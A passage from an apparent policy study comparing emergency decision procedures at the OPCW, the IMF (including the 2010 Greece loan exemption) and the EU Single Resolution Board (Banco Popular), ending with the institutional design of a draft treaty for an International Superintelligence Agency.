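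The inspection team may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. The requesting state can propose an observer, whom the inspected state may refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. The inspected state also sees a draft of the report and can ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons.

Afterwards, the Council reviews the final report and considers whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request was within its scope and whether the requesting state abused its right. Both states can take part in the review. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should pay any of the costs, though paying would do little to deter a rich government. The test-ban treaty is stricter, because its Council could charge the requesting state for the preparations and also suspend that state's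 right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

A divided Council cannot stop an inspection, but it may be unable to act on the results. A finding at the review stage is an ordinary decision on a matter of substance, so it needs 28 of the 41 votes, and 14 members can prevent it by abstaining.

Something similar happened in November 2017, after a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had blamed Syrian government forces for several chemical attacks. Trapp recounts that the Council received two opposing draft decisions and could not agree on a position. The draft from Iran and Russia questioned the investigation, while the one from Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States held Syria responsible for the attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

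The Conference broke the deadlock with a vote in June 2018. When it fails to reach consensus, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. In 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights. The Conference can act when the Council is deadlocked, but it cannot halt a challenge inspection and learns the outcome only afterwards.

The division has also made seats on the Council more contentious. When Russia sought one in 2025, the UK government objected in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* that a state in breach of the convention should not help decide how to apply it. Council members can vote on inspections of their allies' territory, though not of their own.

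### Why no government has asked

In the convention's early years the United States accused Iran of breaches, and Cuba accused the United States of a breach at the Guantánamo Bay naval base, but neither accuser requested a challenge inspection. Trapp confirms that nobody had requested one by 2019, and no request has become public since.

One explanation is that the threat of an inspection deters violations, so no inspection is needed. This is hard to test, because a state that never considered cheating looks the same from outside as one that was deterred. Syria is evidence against it, because the right to demand an inspection did not stop Syria from concealing parts of its weapons programme or carrying out chemical attacks after it joined the convention in 2013. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, a UN official told the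 Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme besides the 26 Syria had declared.

Governments may also fear that the accused state would retaliate with a request of its own. This fear is reasonable because the blocking rule that makes it easy to force an inspection on a rival would also make it hard to stop an inspection of one's own bases. Cuba's accusation suggests where a retaliatory request might have been directed. There is little direct evidence that this fear has deterred any government. Trapp writes that governments seem to have worried about excessive political risks in Syria, but those risks could equally have included a wider confrontation with Russia.

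A third possibility is that they fear finding nothing, because a clean report would help a guilty state. There are some grounds for this fear, since five days may pass before inspectors get access, and that access can be managed. The US-led attack on Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after a suspected chemical attack at Douma, also lends it some support. One target was the Barzah research centre in Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the convention a few months earlier. The attackers evidently did not think this proved Syria innocent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead of launching airstrikes. If Syria had kept to the timetable, inspectors could have been inside a suspected site in the week between Douma and the airstrikes.

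The best-documented explanation is that governments prefer less confrontational methods. Article IX encourages them to ask the other state for clarification first, which it must provide within ten days. They can also ask the Council to obtain clarification or to have experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, they can request a special session of the Conference. Trapp reports that before the war in Syria, members generally settled their concerns through bilateral talks or cooperative procedures, which worked reasonably well, if sometimes slowly.

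Members have kept to these methods even when success was unlikely. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom relied on its own criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but never pursued the allegation formally at the OPCW. Requesting a challenge inspection would have required them to name a site in Russia and disclose the information behind their suspicion, which might have exposed intelligence sources.

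In October 2021, 45 member states sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They found its reply inadequate but did not demand an inspection. In November 2026, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called on the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, and on Sudan to complete a national investigation into alleged attacks there.

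The Council's voting rule was probably not the obstacle. In September 2013 the Council told the Secretariat to inspect any further site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the inspection unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council could not block such an inspection, but nobody used this route either. A government would still have had to make the accusation and accept the consequences if the inspection went badly.

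From 2014 the OPCW instead sent fact-finding missions that Syria had agreed to. Trapp points out that member states had not negotiated the missions' terms, which left the inspectors dependent on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and more open to accusations of bias.

Inspectors gained much wider access only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria's new government told the Security Council that inspectors had made eight visits covering 23 sites by January 2026, without restrictions. The OPCW has since restored Syria's rights. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026.

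## Emergency lending at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency, has used its emergency lending procedure many times, whereas no government is known to have used the 12-hour procedure for chemical weapons inspections. On 9 May 2010 the IMF's Executive Board approved a loan to Greece that was its largest ever relative to the borrower's stake in the Fund. Directors had received the documents three or four days earlier. The same decision relaxed a lending rule for all members, and the rule stayed relaxed until January 2016.

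### Governors, directors and the Managing Director

The Board of Governors is the plenary organ. Each member country appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The governors normally meet once a year and can also vote by mail. They have delegated most of their powers to the Executive Board, whose directors work full time at the Fund's headquarters in Washington and meet several times a week.

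Most directors represent groups of countries. In 2016, 24 directors represented 189 members, and only eight of them spoke for a single country (de Las Casas 2016, *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis*). Since late 2024, there have been 25 directors for 191 members. A director must cast all of the group's votes the same way, so a country that disagrees cannot vote separately. Directors are also officials of the Fund, and the countries that elected them cannot dismiss them between elections, which take place every two years.

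The Managing Director, the executive head, chairs the Executive Board but votes only to break a tie. Staff under the Managing Director negotiate each loan with the borrowing government, and the Board then decides whether to approve it. Directors can put items on the agenda but rely on the staff to tell them how negotiations are going.

A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which roughly reflects the size of its economy and also determines how much it contributes and can borrow. A loan needs a majority of the votes cast, although the Board usually decides by consensus. A few decisions need 85% of the total voting power, and the United States can block these alone because it holds about 16.5%. US law requires Congress to authorise any American vote to amend the Fund's treaty, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) describes this requirement as giving Congress a veto over major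 decisions.

### The emergency procedure of 1995

Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95 forced the Fund to arrange a very large loan in a hurry. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Policies and Procedures*, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, recommended a faster procedure at their 1995 summit in Halifax. The Executive Board agreed on the Emergency Financing Mechanism that September. The mechanism provides a timetable but no extra money. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (1995) sets out the steps.

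1. The Managing Director judges, in consultation with the Board, that a member faces a truly exceptional threat to its financial stability. The member must be ready to negotiate at once and normally has to take some corrective measures before it gets the loan.
2. The Managing Director immediately tells the Board of the plan to use the procedure, the nature of the emergency and the likely timetable.
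3. The staff send the Board a short report on the member's economy as soon as they can.
4. During the negotiations, the staff brief the Board regularly, including on the likely size of the loan, so that directors can give guidance.
5. Once the staff and the government agree, the staff aim to send the Board the documents within about five days.
6. The Board can vote as early as 48 to 72 hours after that.
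7. The Board usually reviews the results one to two months after approving the loan.

Directors ordinarily receive the documents for a loan two weeks before they vote. The emergency procedure cuts this to two or three days, so the Board can vote about eight days after the staff reach agreement with the government. The negotiations have no deadline. During the global financial crisis, Managing Director Dominique Strauss-Kahn told IMF Survey, the Fund's magazine, that agreeing on a programme should take "two weeks at most".

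In 1995 some directors wanted objective criteria for using the procedure, but others replied that nobody could define in advance which crises would qualify. Several wanted to reserve it for crises that might spread to other countries, but most considered this too restrictive. The Board therefore left the use of the procedure to judgement and relied on early briefings to keep directors involved. Directors can assess the final documents quickly only if they have followed the negotiations over the preceding weeks.

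### South Korea, 1997

The procedure could be fast, as in South Korea in 1997. By November foreign banks were refusing to renew their loans to Korean banks, and the central bank was running out of usable dollars. The government announced on 21 November that it would ask the Fund for help. It signed a letter setting out its economic commitments on 3 December, and the Board approved the loan the next day, 13 days after the announcement.

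The loan to Korea was worth about $21 billion, or 1,938% of the country's quota by de Las Casas's count. The Fund made about $5.6 billion available immediately. The Board voted the day after Korea signed its letter of intent, so directors almost certainly had the final terms for less than the full 48 hours.

The first review came two weeks later, on 18 December. By then the loan had not stopped the panic, and the Korean currency was still falling. On 24 December the Fund and the main creditor governments announced faster payments, while those governments pressed their banks to keep lending to Korea. The banks agreed, which probably did at least as much to end the panic as the Fund's speed did.

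The Fund has since given directors slightly more time in another kind of emergency. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, IMF staff proposed that the Board have four business days to consider requests for emergency loans. Under the IMF's *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund’s Emergency Financing*, the Board can activate this faster four-day timetable for three months once the Managing Director determines that a pandemic is severely disrupting members' economies.

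### Article XXVII

The 1995 procedure speeds up lending but doesn't change the Fund's lending rules. Article XXVII of the Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, allows the Board to suspend some of the treaty's rules. The article applies to an emergency or unforeseen circumstances "threatening the activities of the Fund", so a crisis in one member country may not be enough to invoke it.

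The clause lists the provisions that the Board may suspend. Most are in Article V (Sections 2, 3, 7, 8(a)(i) and 8(e)) and cover the Fund's permitted transactions, borrowing conditions, repayment and some charges. The others concern capital transfers (Article VI, Section 2), relations with non-members (Article XI, Section 1) and limits on exchange-rate movements under a system of fixed rates (Schedule C, paragraph 5). While a provision is suspended, the Fund can adopt substitute rules on the same subject.

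| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a provision | Executive Board | 85% of total voting power | One year |
| Extend the suspension | Board of Governors | 85% of total voting power | Two more years |
| End the suspension early | Executive Board | Majority of total voting power | At any time |

The Executive Board cannot prolong its own emergency powers, because only the governors can extend a suspension, and they must first find that the emergency continues. The United States can block a suspension or an extension, but a majority can end one over its objections.

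Article XXIII contains a similar clause for special drawing rights, the reserve asset that the Fund issues to its members. Until 1978 the main clause required a unanimous vote of the directors and let them suspend provisions for only 120 days.

There is no public record of the Fund using Article XXVII. It may seldom need to, because many of its lending rules are Executive Board policies rather than treaty provisions. The Board can change these policies by an ordinary majority and without an end date, as it did for Greece in 2010.

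### The European Stability Mechanism's 85% vote

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), set up in 2012, lends to countries that use the euro. Its Board of Governors, made up of those countries' finance ministers, normally grants loans by "mutual agreement", which means that one vote against blocks a loan but an abstention does not.

Article 4(4) of the treaty published by the European Stability Mechanism (2021) allows an emergency vote on loans. The European Commission and the European Central Bank, which do not vote on the loan, must first both conclude that failing to decide urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area. The governors can then approve the loan with 85% of the votes cast, a lower threshold than usual, but must also move money into a separate reserve to cover the risk.

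Each country's votes match its share of the European Stability Mechanism's (ESM) capital, so a country with more than 15% can still block a loan alone. The ESM's *Explainer on Bulgaria’s accession to the ESM* gives the shares since Bulgaria joined on 29 June 2026. Germany has 26.5%, France 19.9% and Italy 17.5%, so each can block a loan. Spain, with 11.6%, cannot block one alone if everyone votes, but Spain and Belgium together have 15.02%, just enough to do so.

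The threshold applies to votes cast, so an abstention by a large country can give a smaller one a veto. If Germany abstained and everyone else voted, Spain would hold 15.8% of the votes cast and could block the loan alone. This assumes abstentions do not count as votes cast.

The emergency vote removes the only veto the smallest members have. Estonia holds about 0.25% of the capital, and *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia* (Ginter, 2013) discusses how its Supreme Court had to decide whether losing that veto was compatible with democracy, the rule of law and national sovereignty. The court rejected the challenge in July 2012.

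The 2021 text also contains reforms, including a credit line for closing failing banks. Agence Europe's *European Stability Mechanism officially welcomes Bulgaria* reported in June 2026 that Italy was the only euro country that had not yet ratified them. The emergency vote was already in the 2012 treaty, so it does not depend on Italy's ratification.

### The debt test for Greece

In May 2010, before the ESM existed, Greece turned to the other euro governments and the IMF. The IMF then normally lent a country no more than 200% of its quota in a year and a total of 600%, which for Greece would have been less than €6 billion. Greece's IMF loan was €30 billion, more than 3,200% of its quota.

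A loan above the ceiling had to pass four tests, which the Board had adopted in 2002 after several very large loans, including Korea's. The borrower had to face exceptional pressure on its external finances, have prospects of borrowing from private markets again, and have a programme with a reasonably strong chance of success. The remaining test was "a high probability" that the borrower's public debt was sustainable in the medium term, which broadly means that the government could keep paying its debts without defaulting or restructuring them.

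The debt test was meant to stop the Fund from lending to a government that could not repay. Most of the money from such a loan would go to the government's existing creditors. In 2002 the Fund's staff had warned that too much discretion left the Fund open to pressure to make these loans. The Board considered an exception for crises that might spread, but rejected it for fear of favouring large economies.

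Greece could not clearly pass the debt test. The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the Fund's work separately from management, later interviewed the senior officials involved. Its *Two Key IMF Decisions* reports that they were almost evenly split. Some thought Greece could manage without restructuring its debt. Others did not think the debt was sustainable with high probability and wanted a restructuring. A third group shared those doubts but considered a restructuring too risky or impossible in the time available.

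The staff settled on an exemption that allowed the Fund to make a very large loan when there was "a high risk of international systemic spillovers", even if uncertainty made it difficult to say that the country's debt was sustainable with a high probability. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, this compromise allowed all the key senior officials to support the loan to Greece. Those who doubted that Greece's debt was sustainable could record their doubts without opposing the loan.

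### What directors were told and when

In 2003 the Board adopted rules for consulting directors early on very large loans. The rules required staff to inform directors promptly, keep them up to date and consult them before announcing the size of a loan. De Las Casas reconstructed what happened in 2010 from interviews and internal documents.

| Date in 2010 | Event | What directors received |
|---|---|---|
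| 25–26 March | Euro area leaders decide that any rescue would include IMF money | An informal meeting on Greece |
| 15–16 April | Greece asks for preliminary talks | A brief note, with no figure for the loan |
| 23 April | Greece formally requests a loan | |
| 2 May | The staff and Greece reach agreement, and euro area finance ministers endorse it | The size of the loan, just before the public announcement |
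| 5–6 May | | The full documents, including the exemption |
| 9 May | The Board approves the loan and the exemption | |

The Fund met its deadlines. The staff sent the documents within four days of the agreement, and the Board voted 16 days after Greece's formal request. By de Las Casas's count, directors had two days to study the documents and consult their governments.

The earlier briefings had not prepared the Directors for the decision. The April note suggested that Greece would pass all four tests if it carried out a strong programme. Directors repeatedly asked how much the Fund would lend, but nobody told them before 2 May. When one asked about restructuring the debt, the staff replied that it had never been under consideration. Several Directors told the evaluators that they had learned more from the press than from the briefings.

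Directors from euro area countries had better access to information than the others because their governments were negotiating the European part of the loan. These countries held more than 30% of the votes on the Board and had publicly endorsed the package a week before the Board met. The other directors could have voted against the loan or asked for a postponement, but either step might have caused panic in the markets. Some called the Board's meetings "a theatrical exercise".

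The exemption was even harder to spot because the staff had put it in two sentences of their report on Greece. Management had been considering how to change the test since at least the end of April. Internal documents show that officials feared an open change would damage confidence in the loan, and that the staff pointed out they could make the change quietly in the report. Few directors realised what the sentences meant until one of them raised the matter at the meeting on 9 May.

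Some directors then proposed an exception for Greece alone. The Fund's Legal Counsel replied that the Board had no authority to exempt one country, because the Fund must treat all its members alike. Other directors asked for a separate meeting or at least a full paragraph explaining the change. The Board went ahead with the staff's wording, and the Fund's press release on the loan did not mention the exemption.

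The Board could probably have kept the loan on schedule without accepting a permanent change. The Legal Counsel objected to singling out Greece, but that objection would not necessarily have ruled out an exemption open to every member that expired after a few months unless the Board renewed it. Directors who discovered the change during the meeting had little time to draft an alternative.

### The defence and the evaluation

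The staff's main defence was the risk of contagion. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 had set off a global panic, and officials feared that a Greek restructuring would lead investors to sell other countries' debt. European governments did not agree on a rescue fund for other euro countries until the night after the Board's vote. Greece also had a large debt payment due later in May. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro governments firmly opposed a restructuring, and Greece had to accept their position to get their help.

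These were serious reasons to lend quickly, but they do not explain why the staff kept directors uninformed. One reason for secrecy was the risk of leaks, which had been a recurring problem at the Board and could have moved markets. But that risk cannot justify leaving the exemption out of the press release after the Board had approved it.

In 2016, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund had followed its rules on involving the Board early "only in a perfunctory manner", as VOA reported. The office thought the exemption undermined the purpose of the tests. It also found no rigorous analysis of how investors would react elsewhere if Greece did not restructure. Without one, the Fund could not properly compare the danger of restructuring with that of delay.

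The evaluators did not claim the loan itself was clearly wrong. Some of the experts they consulted thought avoiding a restructuring in 2010 was right on balance, while others thought the Fund should have refused to lend on those terms. Private creditors used the delay to reduce their holdings, so less debt was left to cut when Greece restructured in 2012. The Fund's own staff concluded in a 2013 review that an early restructuring would have been better for Greece, though unacceptable to the euro governments.

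The directors interviewed by de Las Casas and his colleagues generally thought that earlier information would have had little or no effect on the final decisions either, but that it would have made the Fund look less partial to Europe and left fewer members feeling excluded. It might also have given directors time to question the exemption separately from the loan, so that they could oppose the rule change without refusing money to Greece.

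### The exemption after Greece

The Fund used the exemption again for Ireland in December 2010 and Portugal in May 2011. Both loans exceeded 2,300% of the borrower's quota. Together, Greece, Ireland and Portugal received nearly 80% of the Fund's lending in the financial years 2011 to 2014, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

The Board removed the exemption on 20 January 2016. The staff now argued that delaying action on a country's debt could harm its recovery and put the Fund's money at risk. Official loans replaced private ones and were repaid first, which left the remaining private creditors worse off. The staff also argued that the exemption encouraged reckless lending. They contradicted the 2010 defence of the exemption by doubting that it limited contagion at all, because investors' worries about the debt remained.

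The US Congress had pressed for the repeal in December 2015, when it approved a long-delayed increase in members' quotas. The new rule still allows very large loans when debt is sustainable but not with a high probability. In such cases, money from other sources, such as savings from a restructuring, must improve the country's debt position and give the Fund enough protection.

The exemption lasted five years and eight months, and nobody had to vote to renew it. A suspension under Article XXVII would have needed 85% of the voting power and could have lasted at most three years, even with the governors' consent. The Board thus changed a policy more easily, and for longer, than it could have suspended a treaty rule in an emergency. E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* notes that international bodies do not always give up such powers.

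Directors responded to the evaluation by supporting the principle that the Fund should change its policies only after careful deliberation by the Board, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Chairman's Summing Up*. The Board's procedures in 2010 already stressed reasonable notice of policy changes. But the 1995 timetable has no separate step for a loan request that also changes a rule, so directors may again have to consider both the loan and the rule change within 48 to 72 hours.

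## Closing a failing bank overnight in the European Union

In June 2017, between one working day and the next, European officials declared the Spanish bank Banco Popular to be failing, sold it to a competitor for one euro and approved the sale. By comparison, the IMF's directors had two days to study the loan to Greece. Banco Popular's shareholders lost everything. Some investors sued, and learned seven years later that they had sued the wrong body.

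### Why the decision cannot wait until morning

A bank lends out most of its customers' money for years at a time but has to repay much of it on demand. If many customers withdraw at once, the bank may run out of money before repaying everyone, so even those who think it is sound have a reason to withdraw early. A public debate about closing a bank could therefore cause it to collapse, so authorities prefer to act while branches and markets are shut and to announce the result before they open.

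Ordinary insolvency does not suit a large bank, because payments stop while a liquidator sorts out the claims. The alternative is resolution, in which a public authority takes control of the bank, makes its owners and some of its creditors bear the losses, and keeps essential services running, for example by selling the whole business.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency in Brussels, can close a failing bank overnight if it is one of the largest in the euro area or operates in several of its countries. The Board's powers come from Regulation 806/2014, as amended. Every participating country has a member in the Board's plenary session, but a smaller executive session decides what happens to a failing bank. The executive session consists of the Chair, the Vice-Chair and four other full-time members, who may not take instructions from any government. The resolution authorities of the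 countries concerned join them. If they cannot all agree by a deadline that the Chair sets, the full-time members decide by simple majority, so no country can veto a decision about its own bank.

When a resolution needs more than €5 billion from the Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay for, the executive session's plan stands unless a member of the plenary session calls a meeting within three hours. A single country's representative can therefore move the decision to the larger body.

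### Article 18 as a timetable

Under Article 18 of the regulation, the Board may put a bank into resolution only on three conditions. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, there must be no reasonable prospect that a private or supervisory measure would save it in time, and resolution must be necessary in the public interest. Resolution meets the last condition if it is a proportionate way to protect financial stability, depositors or public money, and ordinary insolvency would not protect them to the same extent.

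The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the large banks, normally decides whether a bank is failing, after consulting the Board. Delay by the ECB cannot block the procedure, because the Board can make the finding itself if it announces that it intends to and the ECB does not make one within three calendar days.

| Latest time | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed time | ECB | Finds that the bank is failing and tells the Board and the European Commission |
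| No fixed time | Board | Checks the other conditions, adopts a resolution scheme and sends it to the Commission at once |
| 12 hours after sending | Commission | Can ask the Council, where the member governments sit, to object |
| 24 hours after sending | Commission | Endorses the scheme or objects to it |
| 24 hours after sending | Council | Votes, if the Commission has asked it to |
| 8 hours after an objection | Board | Revises the scheme, unless the Council has rejected resolution altogether |

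The Council can decide only two questions. It can find that resolution is not in the public interest, in which case the bank goes into insolvency under national law, or it can approve or reject a material change to the amount taken from the Fund. The regulation's recitals define a material change as 5% or more. The Commission judges the other discretionary choices, such as whether to sell the bank or convert its debts into shares.

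The Council's blocking rule is hard to use because it requires a simple majority, 14 of the 27 governments, and the Council can vote only if the Commission proposes it. Governments that want to stop a chemical weapons inspection within 12 hours can put the matter to a vote themselves.

If the Commission stayed silent, the scheme would probably have no legal effect, although the text leaves some doubt. The Commission must either "endorse" the scheme or object to it, and in 2024 the EU's highest court treated the endorsement as essential. The doubt arises because the text also says the scheme may enter into force only if neither the Commission nor the Council has objected within 24 hours, which seems to imply that silence is enough.

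### Banco Popular, 6 and 7 June 2017

Banco Popular was one of Spain's largest banks and had lost heavily on property loans. By early June customers were withdrawing deposits faster than it could raise cash. The Board and FROB, the Spanish resolution authority, started looking for a buyer a few days before the bank's resolution, when no one had yet formally found it to be failing.

| Time | Decision |
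|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 June | The bank's directors conclude that it is likely to fail and inform the ECB |
| Later that day | The ECB finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail |
| Wednesday 7 June, shortly after 3 a.m. | Banco Santander, a larger Spanish bank, offers one euro |
| 5:13 a.m. | The Commission receives the Board's scheme |
| Reportedly about 6:30 a.m. | The Commission endorses it |
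| The same day | FROB carries out the scheme and Santander takes over |

The European Central Bank's *ECB determined Banco Popular Español S.A. was failing or likely to fail* (2017) attributed the finding to a lack of cash, which would soon have left the bank unable to pay its debts as they fell due. The ECB did not say that the bank's debts exceeded its assets, a distinction investors later emphasized.

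To make the bank saleable, the Board first wrote off the ordinary shares and the "additional tier 1" instruments, bonds designed to absorb losses before other debt, according to a briefing by the European Parliament (2017). It then converted the "tier 2" bonds, which were next in line for losses, into new shares and sold those to Santander for one euro. The owners of both kinds of bond lost about €2 billion in face value. The old shares had been worth about €1.3 billion on the stock exchange the evening before.

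Depositors lost nothing and could use their accounts that morning. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced by Better Regulation, the sale used no state aid and no money from the Fund. Santander took on the bad loans and raised €7 billion from its own shareholders to cope with them.

The price of one euro was open to question. The accounting firm Deloitte had valued Banco Popular for the Board in under two weeks, estimating its worth at between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. If the top of that range was right, the shareholders had lost something of value. But only Santander made an offer, and Banco Popular had little bargaining power because it could not open the next morning.

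### How much could the Commission check?

If the reported time is right, the Commission took 77 minutes to endorse the scheme. Even if it had waited until the Madrid stock exchange opened at nine, it would have had less than four hours. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) gives its reasons in five short recitals, which describe the scheme and state that the Commission agrees with it, in particular with the Board's reasons for thinking resolution was in the public interest. The decision does not separately analyse the valuation or the price.

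The Commission already had access to the Board's work when its own review began at 5:13. Its representative may attend every executive session, speak and see all documents, and the regulation's drafters expected the Commission to check each scheme while the Board was still preparing it. Commission officials could therefore have examined the finding that the bank was failing, the valuation and the choice of a sale before Wednesday morning. Most IMF directors had no comparable access during the negotiations with Greece.

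Still, the buyer and the price were settled only after three in the morning, when an objection would have been very damaging. The Commission legally had until 5:13 a.m. on Thursday to decide, but Banco Popular could not have survived Wednesday, so the 24-hour period gave the Commission no useful time. The Commission could have had real influence only earlier, through its observer, and the public cannot see how much the observer changed the Board's mind.

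### The legal limit behind the design

The Commission has to approve the scheme because the 1958 *Meroni* judgment ruled out delegating wide discretion. In its digest of the 2024 ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that the treaties divide power between named institutions, and that this balance protects everyone subject to EU law. An agency that reconciled conflicting objectives without control would upset that balance.

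In January 2014, in case C-270/12, the Court relaxed the doctrine, allowing an agency to exercise some judgement if the law set limits that a court could check. The case concerned another agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which EU law allows to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, which can speed up a market panic. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the power as too discretionary. The Court refused because, although the agency had to judge how serious a threat was, its power was limited. It could act only against threats to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not adequately dealt with, it had to consult others first, and its bans lapsed after three months unless it renewed them.

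The legislators who adopted Regulation 806/2014 six months later did not rely on that alone. Because resolving a bank means choosing who bears the losses and weighing financial stability against national budgets and investors' property, they left the final assessment of these choices to the Commission and, in some cases, the Council.

The Court approved this arrangement on 18 June 2024, in case C-551/22 P. The Commission and the Council can replace the Board's assessment with their own, and the Board must revise the scheme to match, whereas the High Authority in *Meroni* could only refuse approval. The judgment supports Sarooshi's reading of *Meroni*, at least within the EU. The Court considered the Commission's formal powers and did not require the Commission to have had a practical opportunity to use them on the morning of 7 June.

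### Whom an injured investor can sue

That case began when two foundations that had invested in Banco Popular asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the Board's scheme. The General Court agreed in 2022 to hear the claim but rejected it on the merits. The Commission, which was not the defendant, appealed on whether anyone could challenge the scheme.

The Court of Justice held that nobody could challenge the Board's resolution scheme itself, because only acts with binding legal effects are open to challenge and the scheme had none until the Commission endorsed it. The Commission must therefore defend the whole scheme in court, including the technical parts, which the Court found inseparable from the discretionary ones. An investor who sues the Commission can still argue that the Board's scheme was unlawful.

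The rule gives investors one clear defendant and prevents the Commission from treating its signature as a formality. It was hard on investors who had sued the wrong defendant, because EU law generally allows about two months to bring such a case, and by June 2024 that period had been over for almost seven years. This made little practical difference to the two foundations, which had already lost on the substance of their case.

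Investors who sued both bodies avoided this problem but still lost. In the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court of 1 June 2022* (2022), 20 applicants sought compensation and the annulment of both decisions. According to the Single Resolution Board's *SRB statement on EU Court judgments related to the Banco Popular Español*, the judges upheld the Board's decision and the endorsement and dismissed the action for damages.

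Investors are also guaranteed that no creditor will lose more in a resolution than in an ordinary insolvency. Deloitte compared the two outcomes after the sale and concluded that shareholders and bondholders would have received nothing more from a liquidator. Investors objected that the firm was biased, but the judges rejected this and found no manifest error in the valuation (Euronews, 2023). This standard is lenient because the courts ask only whether a valuation made under such pressure was clearly wrong, and do not produce their own.

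Some owners cannot challenge either decision in court. The Board resolved two Balkan subsidiaries of the Russian bank Sberbank in 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) that Sberbank could not challenge the Board's scheme, because it was merely preparatory, or the Commission's endorsement, because it did not directly concern Sberbank.

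### When the Board decides not to act

The Board needs no endorsement to leave a bank to national insolvency law. ABLV, a Latvian bank, could no longer make payments in dollars after the US Treasury proposed in February 2018 to designate it a money-laundering concern. Ten days later the ECB found that the bank was failing, and the Board decided the same day that resolution was not in the public interest. ABLV argued that the Board had no power to take such a decision, but the Court disagreed on 11 December 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026). Refusing resolution involves fewer choices than adopting a resolution scheme, because the Board selects no tools, commits no money and only ends its own procedure.

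The legal distinction is sound, but a refusal to resolve a bank can still cost others money. Less than three weeks after selling Banco Popular, the Board declined to resolve two banks in the Veneto region of Italy. The Board committed no funds, but its decision helped determine who would pay. The Italian government then wound the banks up itself, using nearly €5 billion of public money and providing further guarantees.

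### What the EU has that an international body lacks

Several things made the overnight sale possible, most of them in place years before. An EU regulation applies directly in every participating country. FROB had to carry out the Board's scheme, and if it had failed to, the Board could have given orders directly to the bank. IAEA inspectors, by comparison, need the inspected state to let them in.

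Officials can act quickly and hear objections later partly because an independent court with compulsory jurisdiction will also hear those objections, and because money can compensate for most of the harm if the officials were wrong. People on the Security Council's terrorism list initially had neither protection.

Money was also available in advance. The Fund's target is 1% of the deposits that national guarantee schemes cover, and Agence Europe's *EU banking sector will not be asked to contribute* (2026) reports that banks would not have to pay in for a third year running unless circumstances changed. Nobody had to negotiate contributions during the night, as European governments had over Greece, though Banco Popular's sale did not need any of this money.

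The Board also writes a resolution plan for each bank while it is still healthy. Banco Popular's 2016 plan was of limited help because it assumed that the Board would convert the bank's debts into shares. That would not have produced the cash the bank needed, so the Board chose a sale instead. The information gathered for the plan was still useful, and the ECB had been supervising the bank continuously.

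Despite these advantages, the EU has seldom used the procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026) acknowledges that member states still handle most failures of small and medium-sized banks through national measures, often with taxpayers' money. The regulation keeps the Commission's 24-hour deadline. It requires the ECB to warn the Board as early as possible when a large bank is at material risk of failing, and lets the Board offer a weak bank to buyers directly. It also changes the public interest test to require the Board to compare how much public support a bank would probably need in resolution and in insolvency.

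## Draft AI treaties that give emergency powers to a small organ

The EU can sell a failing bank overnight because its rules and institutions were already in place. Comparable international rules for AI chips exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners, which no state has adopted. The two most detailed drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both would let one official change the limits on AI computing immediately, for 30 days. That power does not cover chip shipments, but other clauses in both drafts could be used to stop one.

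### The International Superintelligence Agency

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban superintelligence and set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. The drafters say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses. But they specify who acts first, for how long and by what vote, which most AI treaty proposals leave open.

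The agency has the usual three layers. Every member state sits in the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The Executive Council has 15 members. Five seats belong to the UN Security Council's permanent members, and the Conference elects the other ten by region for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote, and none has a veto. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can dismiss them by a two-thirds majority.

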